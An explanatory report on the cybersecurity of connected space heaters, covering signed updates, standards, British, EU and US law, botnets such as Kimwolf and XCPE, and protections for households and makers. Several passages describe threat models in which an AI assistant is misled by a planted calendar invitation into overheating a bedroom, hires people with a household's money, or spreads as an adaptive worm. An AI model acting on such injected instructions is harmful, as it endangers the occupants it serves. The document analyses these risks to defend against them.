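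A signed update relies on a pair of keys. The maker keeps the private key secret and stores the matching public key in every heater. An update then goes through these steps:

1. The maker's engineers send the finished firmware to a signing machine that holds the private key.
2. The machine computes a hash of the file, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. It combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature.
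3. The maker puts the firmware and the signature on its update server.
4. The heater downloads both into a spare part of its storage while the old firmware keeps running.
5. The heater computes the hash itself and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If they don't match, it deletes the download.
6. The heater checks that the version number is higher than its current one. Without this step, an attacker could send it an old version that has a genuine signature and a known flaw.
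7. The heater restarts with the new firmware, and goes back to the old copy if the new one fails to start.

RSA, a widely used signature method, shows why only the maker can produce the signature. If the hash is $h$, the maker computes the signature $s$ and the heater checks it with

$$s = h^{d} \bmod n, \qquad s^{e} \bmod n = h,$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. The private key is $d$, and the public key consists of $n$ and $e$.

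In a toy example, $n = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$. To sign a hash of 4, the maker computes $4^7 = 16{,}384$ and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The heater computes $16^3 = 4{,}096$, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33 and so matches the hash. If someone had altered the firmware so that its hash was 5, the heater would still get 4 from the signature and would reject the file.

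With numbers this small, anyone could work out $d$ from the factors of 33. In practice, $n$ typically has more than 600 digits. Many small devices use a different method with shorter keys, but the steps are the same.

A signature proves that the firmware came from the maker, but not that it works. The faulty update that shut down Nest's thermostats came from Nest itself. A maker can limit such damage by sending an update to 1% of its heaters first and waiting a few days before sending it to the rest.

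If someone steals the private key, they can sign any firmware, and every heater with the matching public key will accept it. They still have to deliver the firmware, perhaps by breaking into the update server or using an infected device in the home. The maker should therefore keep the key separate from the update server, so that one break-in doesn't give an intruder both the key and a way to deliver firmware.

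Recovering from a stolen key is difficult. The maker can send an update that replaces the public key, but the thief could do the same first and lock the maker out. If the chip stores the public key permanently and has no spare, no update can replace it, and the only complete remedy is new hardware.

Makers can reduce this risk with a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. An intruder who controls the connected computer could still use the module to sign a malicious file, so it's sensible to require approval from two people. Using a separate key for each model also limits how many heaters one theft can affect.

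### What the standards ask for

The best-known security baseline for household devices is *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020), published by the European standards body ETSI and usually called EN 303 645. It has 13 groups of security provisions. Makers must meet some of the provisions to claim compliance, and the others are recommendations. ETSI says the standard covers connected appliances and smart home assistants. A companion document describes how laboratories should test products against it.

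Beyond the basic measures, a device must make it impractical to guess passwords over the network, unless it is too limited to do so. It could, for example, add a delay after each failed attempt. A device should also keep working locally when it loses its network connection, so the buttons on a heater should still work when the maker's cloud service is down.

ETSI released a newer version of EN 303 645 in September 2024, but British law still cites the 2020 version. This matters less than it might seem, because Ahmadi (2023), in *EN 303 645 Ecosystem Update*, described the planned revision as making no major technical changes to the security provisions.

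The US standards institute NIST published its own security baseline for consumer products in 2022 (Fagan, Megas and colleagues). It covers the whole product, including the phone app, the hub and the cloud service. It lists six technical capabilities: identifying the product's parts, changing its settings, protecting data, controlling access, updating software and detecting security problems. The maker also has to provide documentation, receive reports, tell customers about flaws and teach them to use the product safely.

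NIST's baseline describes results and lets a heater's maker choose how to achieve them. Its requirement to detect security problems would be especially useful for heaters that currently keep no log. But the baseline is voluntary unless a law, a customer or a labelling scheme adopts it.

Matter certification is narrower. It mainly tests whether a product correctly uses Matter, a common language that lets smart-home products from different companies work together. Correct use includes some security measures. Each product carries a certificate that lets the owner's app check its origin during set-up, and commands between devices the owner has approved are encrypted.

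Matter also lets the maker of a thermostat set a maximum temperature that a remote command can't exceed. The default is 30°C, which is too hot for a baby's bedroom. Matter certification doesn't test the maker's own cloud or set a minimum support period, so a certified heater could still be vulnerable through the maker's app. The organisation behind Matter offers a separate, voluntary security certification.

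Governments have turned very different amounts of this into law:

| Measure | ETSI standard | British law | EU Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique passwords | Required | Required, or the user sets one | Requires protection from unauthorised access |
| Signed updates | Requires a check that each network update is authentic | Not required | Requires secure updates, without naming a method |
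| Secure boot | Recommended | Not required | Requires protection against altered software, without naming a method |
| Encrypted communication | Required | Not required | Required for relevant data |
| Few exposed services | Required | Not required | Required |
| A channel for reporting flaws | Required | Required | Required |

The rules also differ in their reach and penalties:

| Rules | Products covered | Maximum penalty | Support period | Devices already sold |
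|---|---|---|---|---|
| British product security law | Most consumer products that connect to a network | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 a day | The maker chooses it and must publish it | Not covered if first sold before 29 April 2024 |
| EU radio equipment rules | Radio equipment that connects to the internet, with exceptions | Each member state decides | No minimum | Not covered if on the market before 1 August 2025 |
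| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most hardware and software that connects to a device or network | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | At least five years, unless the expected use is shorter | Reporting duties only |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Consumer wireless products whose makers apply | None for staying out | The maker has to disclose it | No obligation |

### Britain

The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* lets ministers set security requirements for connected products. The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) contain the three requirements now in force, which took effect on 29 April 2024. They apply to smart heaters, but not to medical devices, car chargers, vehicles, most smart meters or ordinary laptops, some of which have their own rules.

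Under the password rule, a maker can't number its passwords "password1" and "password2", or take them from the serial number without encrypting it or applying a similar protection. The rule doesn't apply while the heater is in its factory state, so a maker can use a shared password for the first set-up if the set-up replaces it. The definition of a password also excludes cryptographic keys, so a maker could put the same key in every heater without breaking the rule.

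The regulations require a maker to publish how long it will provide security updates, but set no minimum. A maker could lawfully promise one year of updates for a heater that lasts 15, leaving the owner with no promised fixes for the other 14. The maker can extend the published period but not shorten it. If it sells the heater on its own website, it must show the period as prominently as the heater's main features, so buyers can at least compare products before paying.

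Importers and shops have duties too, and a shop can't sell a heater that it knows breaks the rules. Section 54 of the Act, *Meaning of “UK consumer connectable product”*, limits these duties to products that no business has supplied to a customer before. This excludes most second-hand heaters, but the duties still apply to returned heaters and heaters reconditioned by the maker.

The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the law. It can order a company to comply or stop selling a product, and it can order a recall if the company's own response is inadequate and weaker measures would not deal with the risk. The maximum fixed fine is £10 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is greater, so a company with £1 billion in revenue could face a £40 million fine. In its guidance, *Regulations*, the Office promises a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach, so penalties in ordinary cases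 will probably be far smaller.

The British government said in its October 2026 budget that it would consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials are likely to consider expanding the 2022 Act.

### The European Union

The EU currently relies on its radio equipment rules, which cover a heater with Wi-Fi but not one with only a cable connection. Since 1 August 2025, these rules have barred internet-connected radio equipment from harming the network or misusing its resources, a requirement aimed at botnets. Equipment that handles personal data must protect that data, and equipment that can transfer money must guard against fraud.

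A maker can usually show compliance by following European standards called EN 18031. The European Commission accepts these standards as sufficient unless the product lets users go without a password, in which case an outside body must assess it. According to CAICT, a Chinese research institute that tracks foreign regulation, these cybersecurity rules end on 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act replaces them.

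The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (EUR-Lex, 2024) applies directly in every member state. It covers the device, its software, and any cloud service from the maker that the device needs to perform one of its functions. This is a major improvement over a rule that covers only the heater.

Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. TechTarget notes that a flaw counts as actively exploited only if attackers have used it, so makers don't have to report every routine bug.

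A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The maker must also inform affected users.

These duties also apply to old products. If a maker learns this month that criminals are exploiting a flaw in a heater it stopped supporting in 2022, it must report the flaw and tell affected owners, but the Act doesn't require it to write a patch. It might only tell owners that the safest option is to disconnect the heater from Wi-Fi. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that makers don't have to search their old products for flaws, so a maker may never find the flaws it would have to report.

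Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027 and apply to each heater that reaches the EU market from then on, even if the model is older. A heater that reached the market before that date is generally exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies it later. A retailer could therefore still sell exempt heaters from its stock in 2028.

The five years of updates that many summaries mention is a minimum. *CHAPTER II*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles, states that the period "shall be at least five years" unless people are expected to use the product for less time. The Act also requires the support period to reflect how long people will use the product. A maker that expects its heater to last 15 years would struggle to justify stopping after five, although it may consider what competitors offer and how long its suppliers support their parts. The Commission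 can set longer minimum periods for particular kinds of product if makers choose inadequate ones.

EUR-Lex lists the Act as changed since its publication, but the main deadline is still December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, updated in September 2026. The Commission has also adopted rules on when national authorities may delay sharing a report with their counterparts abroad, because leaked details of an unfixed flaw could help attackers.

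The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws, proposes a single entry point for security reports that companies must currently send under different laws. One member state's comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) cite a joint paper, supported by six countries including Germany and France, that calls the entry point inadequate and favours making the reporting rules themselves more alike. Either approach would simplify reporting more than it would affect the security of a connected heater.

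### The United States

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for consumer wireless products, overseen by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The label builds on NIST's consumer baseline. Shoppers will be able to scan a code beside the mark to see how long the maker promises updates and whether they install automatically.

The FCC paused the programme in June 2025 over concerns about UL Solutions, the testing company due to lead it. Neenan (2026) reports that UL Solutions was part of a joint venture with a Chinese firm and had testing sites in China. UL Solutions stepped down in December. FCC records show that CTIA Certification, one of the companies chosen to issue labels, had already withdrawn in August.

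In April 2026, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) named the label's new lead administrator, an industry group that certifies connected products. The FCC was still finalizing the arrangements then. Even once the label is available, a company with poor security can choose not to apply for it.

Some states have binding rules. California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020. For a device that people log in to from outside the home network, a unique password counts as reasonable, as does making the owner set a new one before first use. Only government lawyers can enforce the law, so customers can't use it to sue the maker.

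### One heater in three markets

Suppose a company starts selling the same 1,500-watt Wi-Fi heater in Britain, Germany and California this month. It has to meet electrical safety standards in each place, and in Britain it may later have to meet the planned load-control rules too. For cybersecurity in Britain, it must:

- give each heater a unique password or have the owner choose one;
- publish a contact for reporting flaws, and say when people who report one will get an acknowledgement and updates;
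- publish the date until which it will provide security updates;
- supply a statement of compliance, which can be digital, and keep a copy for ten years or the support period, whichever is longer;
- investigate possible breaches of these rules, fix any it finds and notify the authorities.

Britain treats a product as meeting these requirements if it has a current security label from Singapore or a basic one from Japan. A company that already sells in Singapore or Japan could therefore avoid some extra work.

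In Germany, the company must currently:

- show that the heater meets the radio equipment rules on protecting networks and, if it handles account details or other personal data, on protecting privacy;
- report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents on time, and inform affected users.

For every heater that it places on the EU market from 11 December 2027, it must also:

- assess the cybersecurity risks and design the heater to reduce them;
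- supply it without known exploitable vulnerabilities;
- provide free security updates throughout the support period, normally installed automatically unless the owner opts out;
- list the main software components, so that it can tell when a flaw in someone else's code affects the heater;
- keep technical documents that show how the heater complies.

The maker of an ordinary heater can normally check its own compliance. Smart locks and general-purpose home assistants are in a stricter category, and their makers need an outside assessment unless they fully follow an approved standard.

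In California, the company must provide reasonable security. The simplest way to do this is to use the unique passwords it already needs for Britain. It can also apply for the Cyber Trust Mark once applications open. If it falsely advertises the heater as secure, the Federal Trade Commission can act against it for deceiving customers.

It may be cheapest for a manufacturer to build one heater that meets the EU rules and sell it everywhere, since a separate, less secure version would need its own firmware and testing. The support period is easier to vary by market because it depends partly on what the manufacturer promises. The company could advertise ten years of updates in Germany and two in California for identical hardware, though it would have little reason to withhold a patch it had already written.

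### Do the rules cover AI?

The British regulations don't mention AI, and neither do the parts of the Act that set out makers' duties and penalties. The Cyber Resilience Act mentions it mainly to settle how its requirements fit with those of the EU's AI Act for high-risk AI systems. Its introductory text refers to attacks on AI systems, such as planting bad examples in training data, rather than attacks by them. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such laws, records that a further provision linking the two Acts took effect on 2 August 2026.

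The rules don't mention AI specifically, but this matters little for break-ins. Makers must provide unique passwords whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent is guessing, and they must report an exploited flaw whoever exploited it. Rules that named AI could be harder to apply, because investigators often can't tell whether an AI sent a command.

The gap is more serious when an AI agent has the owner's permission. If a stranger's calendar invitation misleads the agent into overheating a bedroom, the heater has received a valid command from an approved account. Its maker may have met every British requirement, because the rules on passwords, flaw reports and support periods don't limit how hot a heater may make a room or require confirmation before it turns on at night.

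The Cyber Resilience Act might fill part of this gap, because a maker's risk assessment must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. By late 2027, a heater maker will struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee customers connecting AI agents. A regulator could therefore expect the maker to consider the risk of an agent being misled, and perhaps to build in a temperature limit. But the Act doesn't explicitly require either, and a maker could reply that the flaw was in another company's agent.

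Liability law may give makers a stronger incentive. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules, which Martin says extend strict liability to software, including defects caused by missing security updates. Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January on whether to treat software and AI systems as products under consumer protection law. If it recommends this and Parliament agrees, someone hurt by a misled agent might have a claim against its developer.

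The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that the British government will also explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address the risk of AI systems escaping human control. The bill is about essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so it wouldn't apply to most heater makers. But it would cover companies able to control at least 300 MW of electrical load, equal to 200,000 heaters running at 1,500 watts each.

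## How well do these protections work, and would they stop an AI attacker?

Many makers of connected devices still neglect basic security. In a worldwide sample of 491 makers, only 41% gave researchers a way to report flaws. Criminals have taken over millions of TV boxes, cameras and routers, apparently without AI, and manufacturers had shipped some of those devices with malware. Unique passwords and prompt updates would close the easiest ways in for an AI attacker too, but they do little against an AI that sends commands through the household's assistant or the maker's cloud. The best protection against such commands is a limit that the heater's software can't change.

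### How many makers accept reports of flaws?

*The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) found that 199 of 491 makers (41%) had a way to report flaws in 2025, up from under 10% in 2018. Only 136 makers, or 28% of the total, also gave a timetable for responding, which British law requires.

The sample gives equal weight to a brand that sells a few hundred gadgets and one that sells millions, so it probably makes the devices in people's homes look worse than they are. Among makers of popular products in British shops, Panesar and colleagues found that 86% had a reporting policy, including every maker they sampled at Currys, John Lewis and Argos. On Amazon's British site, nine out of 15 had one. Makers of heating equipment may do worse than average, because only a third of the makers in the environmental control category (seven)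 had a policy.

Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* reports similar results for better-known brands. Of 75 makers of popular devices, 28% had no security contact that a researcher could easily find.

A published policy doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a report. Tefal's product manuals give a web address for reporting flaws, but the address had stopped working by 2025. In 2018, a researcher used the City of York Council's reporting programme to warn that its recycling app exposed users' personal data. The council reported the researcher to the police, who found no offence.

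### Do buyers know how long updates will last?

Which?'s *How long will your smart tech last?* describes a check of 128 brands within days of the British rules taking effect in April 2024. It found a clear policy for 76 brands (59%), an unclear policy for 23 and no policy for 29. More brands may have complied since.

The promised support periods varied widely. Tado promised at least ten years for its thermostats and radiator valves, while Hive, Drayton and Worcester Bosch promised at least two years for their valves. Some makers provide updates for longer than they promise. Google, for example, was still sending critical updates to one Nest thermostat after its official support ended in 2022.

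Buyers in the United States get less information. In autumn 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, checked 184 products, including thermostats, smart plugs and door locks. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that 163 of the product pages gave no support period. For 124 of the products, staff also found no support period in a Google search of up to three minutes. One page advertised "lifetime" support for a device whose security updates had stopped in 2021.

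The largest of these studies, *Missing, Present and Conflicting* by Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán, covers 34,187 product pages in European online shops. It found a support period on 15% to 92% of pages at two Dutch retailers, depending on the type of device. Amazon's European sites gave one for 0.4% of products, although every page had a field for it, and Temu gave none. The Dutch consumer regulator has required large online shops to show this information since 2020, so the contrast is good evidence that rules work better when a regulator also checks the shops. The study covered cameras, printers, speakers, televisions and watches, but not heaters.

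Even a stated period may be wrong. Vetrivel and colleagues often found that the shop's site and the maker's site gave different periods for the same product. The shops tended to give the shorter one.

These studies measure what makers promise and don't check whether they deliver it. Panesar and colleagues estimate that fixing a reported flaw often takes 30 to 90 days. There seems to be no good public measurement of how long households then take to install the fix on an appliance. That delay probably depends mostly on whether the appliance updates itself, because few people would think to check a heater for updates.

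### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Looking at which devices get hijacked into botnets is a harsher test of security than checking manufacturers' websites. The largest recent botnets consist mainly of cheap Android TV boxes, which people often buy to watch pirated channels.

| Botnet | Size | Main devices | How criminals got control | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADBOX 2.0 | Over 10 million | TV boxes and other uncertified Android devices | Malware installed before sale, at first start-up or through unofficial apps | Advertising fraud |
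| Aisuru | At least hundreds of thousands | Cameras, video recorders and routers | Guessed passwords and exploited flaws | Flooding websites with traffic, renting out home connections |
| Kimwolf | Over 2 million | TV boxes | Reached boxes with no password through other software in the home | The same, plus fraud and break-ins to online accounts |
| XCPE | Over 1.3 million | TV boxes | The manufacturer added the malware | Advertising fraud, renting out home connections |

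The rented connections are known as residential proxies. A customer pays to send internet traffic through a stranger's home so it appears to come from there. Some people agree to this for money, but many owners of these TV boxes did not know it was happening.

Kimwolf is the most relevant of the four to heaters because it got past home routers. A proxy customer should be able to use someone's home connection only to reach the public internet. Krebs on Security (2026) explains that Kimwolf instead used proxy services to reach other devices on the same home network. Two-thirds of the devices it infected were TV boxes with no security.

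The home router therefore protects devices less than it seems to. If a device in the home already runs proxy software, a stranger may be able to go through it to reach a heater that the router would otherwise hide. However, Kimwolf's operators were after TV boxes, and a heater that requires a key for local commands would still have rejected their commands.

Aisuru did the most damage to other people's websites. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, Aisuru's operators issued more than 200,000 attack commands. The largest attacks by Aisuru and three related botnets reached about 30 trillion bits per second. Some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars.

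None of these accounts describes anyone using an infected device to hurt its owner. The criminals wanted internet connections they could sell, so they would have no use for a heater's ability to produce heat. However, Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) notes that investigators also found the XCPE malware in devices for remote healthcare, which would be much more useful than a TV box to someone who wanted to hurt people.

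### How many devices were infected before sale?

The most reliable figure is XCPE's 1.3 million. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, deliberately created the botnet to make money. Google requires security tests for Android devices. Videostrong got around them by loading the malware just after the owner first switched on the box, so a laboratory could have examined a new box and found nothing wrong.

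BADBOX 2.0 was much larger, but its total doesn't separate devices infected before sale from those infected later. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes the malware as pre-installed on over 10 million devices. Claremont Graduate University (2025) also lists infection through a download at first start-up and through apps from unofficial stores.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that many Kimwolf boxes may also have come with proxy software, but nobody has published a count. Adding the botnets together would count some boxes twice, since Krebs on Security found signs that Kimwolf's operators had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel. At least 1.3 million devices, and probably several million, were infected before sale.

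Most measures in security law can't protect users from a dishonest manufacturer. Requiring signed updates, for example, doesn't help if the manufacturer wrote the malware. An honest brand can also unknowingly sell devices containing malware if it buys finished hardware from a supplier and never examines the firmware.

### What did court orders and police action achieve?

Google sued BADBOX 2.0's operators in New York in July 2025. Six months later, Google and the FBI were still trying to find them.

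Authorities got further against the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets. On 19 March 2026, American investigators used court warrants to seize internet domains and servers that controlled four botnets with a combined total of more than three million devices. Canadian and German police acted against suspected operators at the same time. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, according to Krebs on Security.

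Two more operations followed. In July, the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a proxy network that investigators had linked to a botnet called Popa. Poireault (2026) reports in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* that variants of Mirai had infected devices in that network, ten years after the original Mirai. The XCPE takedown came in late October. Google expects it to cut criminals off from at least 10 million other devices, because it also disabled the servers of companies that had bought access from Videostrong.

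Seizing a server stops the operator from giving orders, but it leaves the malware and the weakness on each device. Kimwolf's operators lost command servers twice in December 2025, and Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7* describes how they rebuilt their system to survive further seizures. Other criminals copied Kimwolf's method and competed for the same devices.

In January 2026, the security firm Synthient published the weakness that the Kimwolf botnet was using, and dozens of proxy companies fixed their networks. These fixes may have been the most useful step against Kimwolf. They broke the botnet into smaller pieces that network operators could manage more easily, and they helped protect boxes that will probably never receive an update, without their owners having to do anything.

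Police would have more trouble with an AI worm that ran on the infected devices, because it might have no central server to seize and arresting its creator wouldn't stop it. Fixing the weakness it used would still help, at least until it found another.

### Which protection works against which route?

The table rates how well each protection would stop an AI system from overheating a room with a connected heater. "Hardware limit" means having both a thermal cut-out and a mechanical thermostat that caps the room temperature, and the firmware cannot change either one.

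| Route | Hardware limit | Unique password | Update | Network separation | Traffic monitoring | Payment checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant misled | Strong | None | Some | None | None | None |
| Known flaw | Strong | Some | Strong | Some | Some | None |
| Unknown flaw | Strong | Some | None | Some | Some | None |
| Maker's cloud compromised | Strong | None | None | None | None | None |
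| AI running on a device | Strong | Some | Some | Some | Some | None |
| People hired | Some | None | None | None | None | Some |

A **hardware limit** works no matter who sends the command, which is why it gets the best ratings. But most connected heaters probably have only the cut-out, which can let a room reach 35°C. The Govee recall also shows that heaters can reach shops without meeting the safety standard. A hired worker could remove the limit or push the heater against a bed. A hardware limit also can't keep the heating on during a freeze.

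**A unique password** protects against password guessing, which is how Mirai spread and was still the main method of attack in Forescout's decoy study. A password would also have protected many of the TV boxes that Kimwolf took over. It is rated only "some" against flaws because certain flaws let an attacker skip the login. An AI worm can also try another way in. A password doesn't stop a misled assistant, which already has the owner's permission, or commands from the maker's cloud, which doesn't need the heater's password.

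**Update.** Installing an update that removes a known flaw stops attacks that depend on that flaw. Nobody can write an update for a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Installing updates quickly would slow a worm like the Toronto one, which used newly published flaws, but it could still get in through bad settings and weak passwords. Google's changes to Gemini show that a company can improve an assistant after an attack, though differently worded attacks might still mislead it. Updating the heater doesn't stop an intruder who has broken into the cloud service it connects to.

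**Network separation.** Many home routers can run a second network, often called a guest network. If the TV box is on one network and the heater is on the other, malware on the box shouldn't be able to reach the heater. People often put all their smart devices on the guest network, which protects their laptops but leaves the heater on the same network as the TV box. Separation doesn't stop commands that arrive through the cloud, including those from an assistant.

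**Traffic monitoring.** In January 2026, Krebs on Security reported that nearly a quarter of the security firm Infoblox's customers had a device that had tried to look up a Kimwolf-related address since October. Monitoring can find infected devices, though these lookups don't reveal how many each customer had. But it depends on the attack producing unusual traffic or using addresses that somebody has already identified. It could miss a harmful command sent to a heater through its maker's cloud, because the heater would contact the same server as on any other day.

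**Payment checks** could stop an assistant from hiring a stranger with the household's money if the bank asks the owner to approve each new payee. They wouldn't help if the AI used somebody else's account. They are rated "none" for the other routes because turning up a heater doesn't require a payment.

Only the hardware limit in the table does much against a misled assistant or a compromised cloud, and neither attack needs a flaw in the heater. Restricting the assistant to a list of permitted actions, or having it ask for the owner's approval, would help more than an update. Securing the cloud is mostly up to the maker.

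### What do faster attackers change?

A device is exposed from the day attackers start using a flaw until the day it gets the fix. Suppose a maker publishes a flaw and a fix on day 0, an AI agent has an exploit by day 1, and the median device gets the update on day 30. The median exposure is

$$30 - 1 = 29 \text{ days},$$

and half of the devices are exposed for longer. If attackers had needed 15 days to write the exploit, the median exposure would have been 15 days.

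To see how many homes this affects, suppose there are 100,000 of these heaters and the same share of the remaining owners update each day. After $t$ days, the number still vulnerable is

$$100{,}000 \times 2^{-t/30}.$$

An attacker who takes 30 days to write the exploit finds 50,000 vulnerable heaters, while one who takes a day finds about 97,700. Cutting the time from a day to an hour would add only about 2,200 more. The maker could make a much bigger difference by having its heaters update themselves. With a median delay of three days, the median exposure would fall from 29 days to two.

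Measurements cover only part of this timeline, and they suggest it is optimistic. Attackers may find a flaw while the maker is still working on the fix. Suppose an AI finds the flaw the day after a researcher reports it, the fix takes 30 to 90 days, and the median owner takes another 30 days to install it. That owner's device is then exposed for 59 to 119 days. The 30-day installation time is an assumption.

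The Kimwolf botnet is a real example. It showed its first signs of activity on 1 October 2025, and Synthient published the weakness 93 days later, on 2 January 2026. Weeks after that, the malware was still on millions of devices. A faster exploit would hardly have mattered to the owners of those devices, because no update was coming.

The same is true of an appliance whose support has ended. If a radiator valve has two years of promised updates and lasts 15, it may go 13 years without fixes, more than 160 times as long as the 29-day exposure. AI makes those years riskier because an attacker can use it to search old firmware for flaws with little effort.

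AI may also make unusual devices worth attacking. Nicolas Papernot, whose team built the Toronto worm, says that makers secured household gadgets poorly because they seemed like low-value targets, and that malware that adapts to each device changes this (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Hackers' new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*).

He is right about adaptation, but criminals were already attacking millions of low-value devices. They chose TV boxes because one method worked on all of them. A brand with 5,000 heaters has so far had some protection because it was too small to be worth attacking. AI is more likely to remove that protection than any other.

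### What a household can do

These steps are in rough order of benefit for someone worried about physical harm, based on how many routes each one closes.

1. Buy a heater without a network connection. An AI system can't switch it on from a distance unless someone connects it to a smart plug, so the only route left in the table is a person in the room. The owner loses the ability to warm the house before coming home. Someone who already has a connected heater can get most of the same benefit by removing it from the Wi-Fi and using its buttons.
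2. If the heater has to be connected, limit the harm it can do. Keep it at least three feet from bedding and curtains, and choose one with a maximum temperature that only a button on the heater can change. Don't put it in the bedroom of a baby or of someone who can't get out of bed.
3. Leave heaters, ovens and door locks off the list of devices that an AI assistant can control. This costs little and closes a route that needs no hacking.
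4. Get rid of unbranded TV boxes, especially those that promise free pay-TV channels. Changing the password won't clean a box that came with malware.
5. Use a separate, strong password for the heater's account, and turn on a second login check if the maker offers one. Protect the email account in the same way, because it can probably reset the heater's password.
6. Compare support periods before buying, and turn on automatic updates. Ten years of promised updates are worth paying extra for in something that will stay on the wall for 15.
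7. Put the heater on a different network from TV boxes and visitors' devices, and have the bank ask before an AI agent pays anyone new.

### What a maker can do

A maker should start with the hardware limit, because it still works when all other protections fail, including the maker's own security. Adding a mechanical thermostat makes each heater slightly more expensive, which is probably why few makers would do it unless a standard or a large customer required it.

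Protecting the cloud comes next, because a single break-in there could reach every customer. The maker can keep the update key on a separate system, limit how many heaters the cloud can switch per minute, and require two people to approve any change that affects every heater.

The factory settings are cheaper to fix. Kimwolf could not have used a heater that left the factory with a unique password and no open debugging port, and these settings don't depend on the owner doing anything. Companies that sell another firm's hardware under their own brand should also test the firmware for several weeks after first start-up, because Videostrong's malware did not appear at first start-up.

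Automatic updates matter more as the heater gets older, and the maker should support it for as long as people will actually keep it. The maker also needs a working address for reporting security flaws and someone to answer the reports. This is the cheapest measure, but 59% of the makers in Panesar and colleagues' sample had not taken it.

### What an internet provider can do

Providers supply many of the routers between household devices and the internet, and those routers were among the devices in the botnets. Updating them automatically is therefore the most valuable thing a provider can do. Providers could also supply routers that isolate smart devices from each other unless the owner connects them. This would fix the common mistake of putting the heater and the TV box on the same guest network, though some devices would need extra setup.

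An internet provider can also see when a customer's home contacts a known botnet server. It can block the connection and warn the customer. Ideally, the warning says what kind of device is responsible, because few people will unplug an infected TV box after a vague message about "unusual activity". This work takes staff time and raises privacy questions, since the provider has to examine which addresses its customers look up.

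Filtering floods of outgoing traffic mainly protects people other than the device's owner, but internet providers have their own reasons to do it. In October 2025, Krebs on Security reported that most of the Aisuru botnet's attack traffic was coming from devices on American networks such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, and that this made it harder to limit the damage to other customers. This filtering would not detect an attack on a heater, because an encrypted command to overheat a bedroom looks the same to the provider as one to warm it by a degree.
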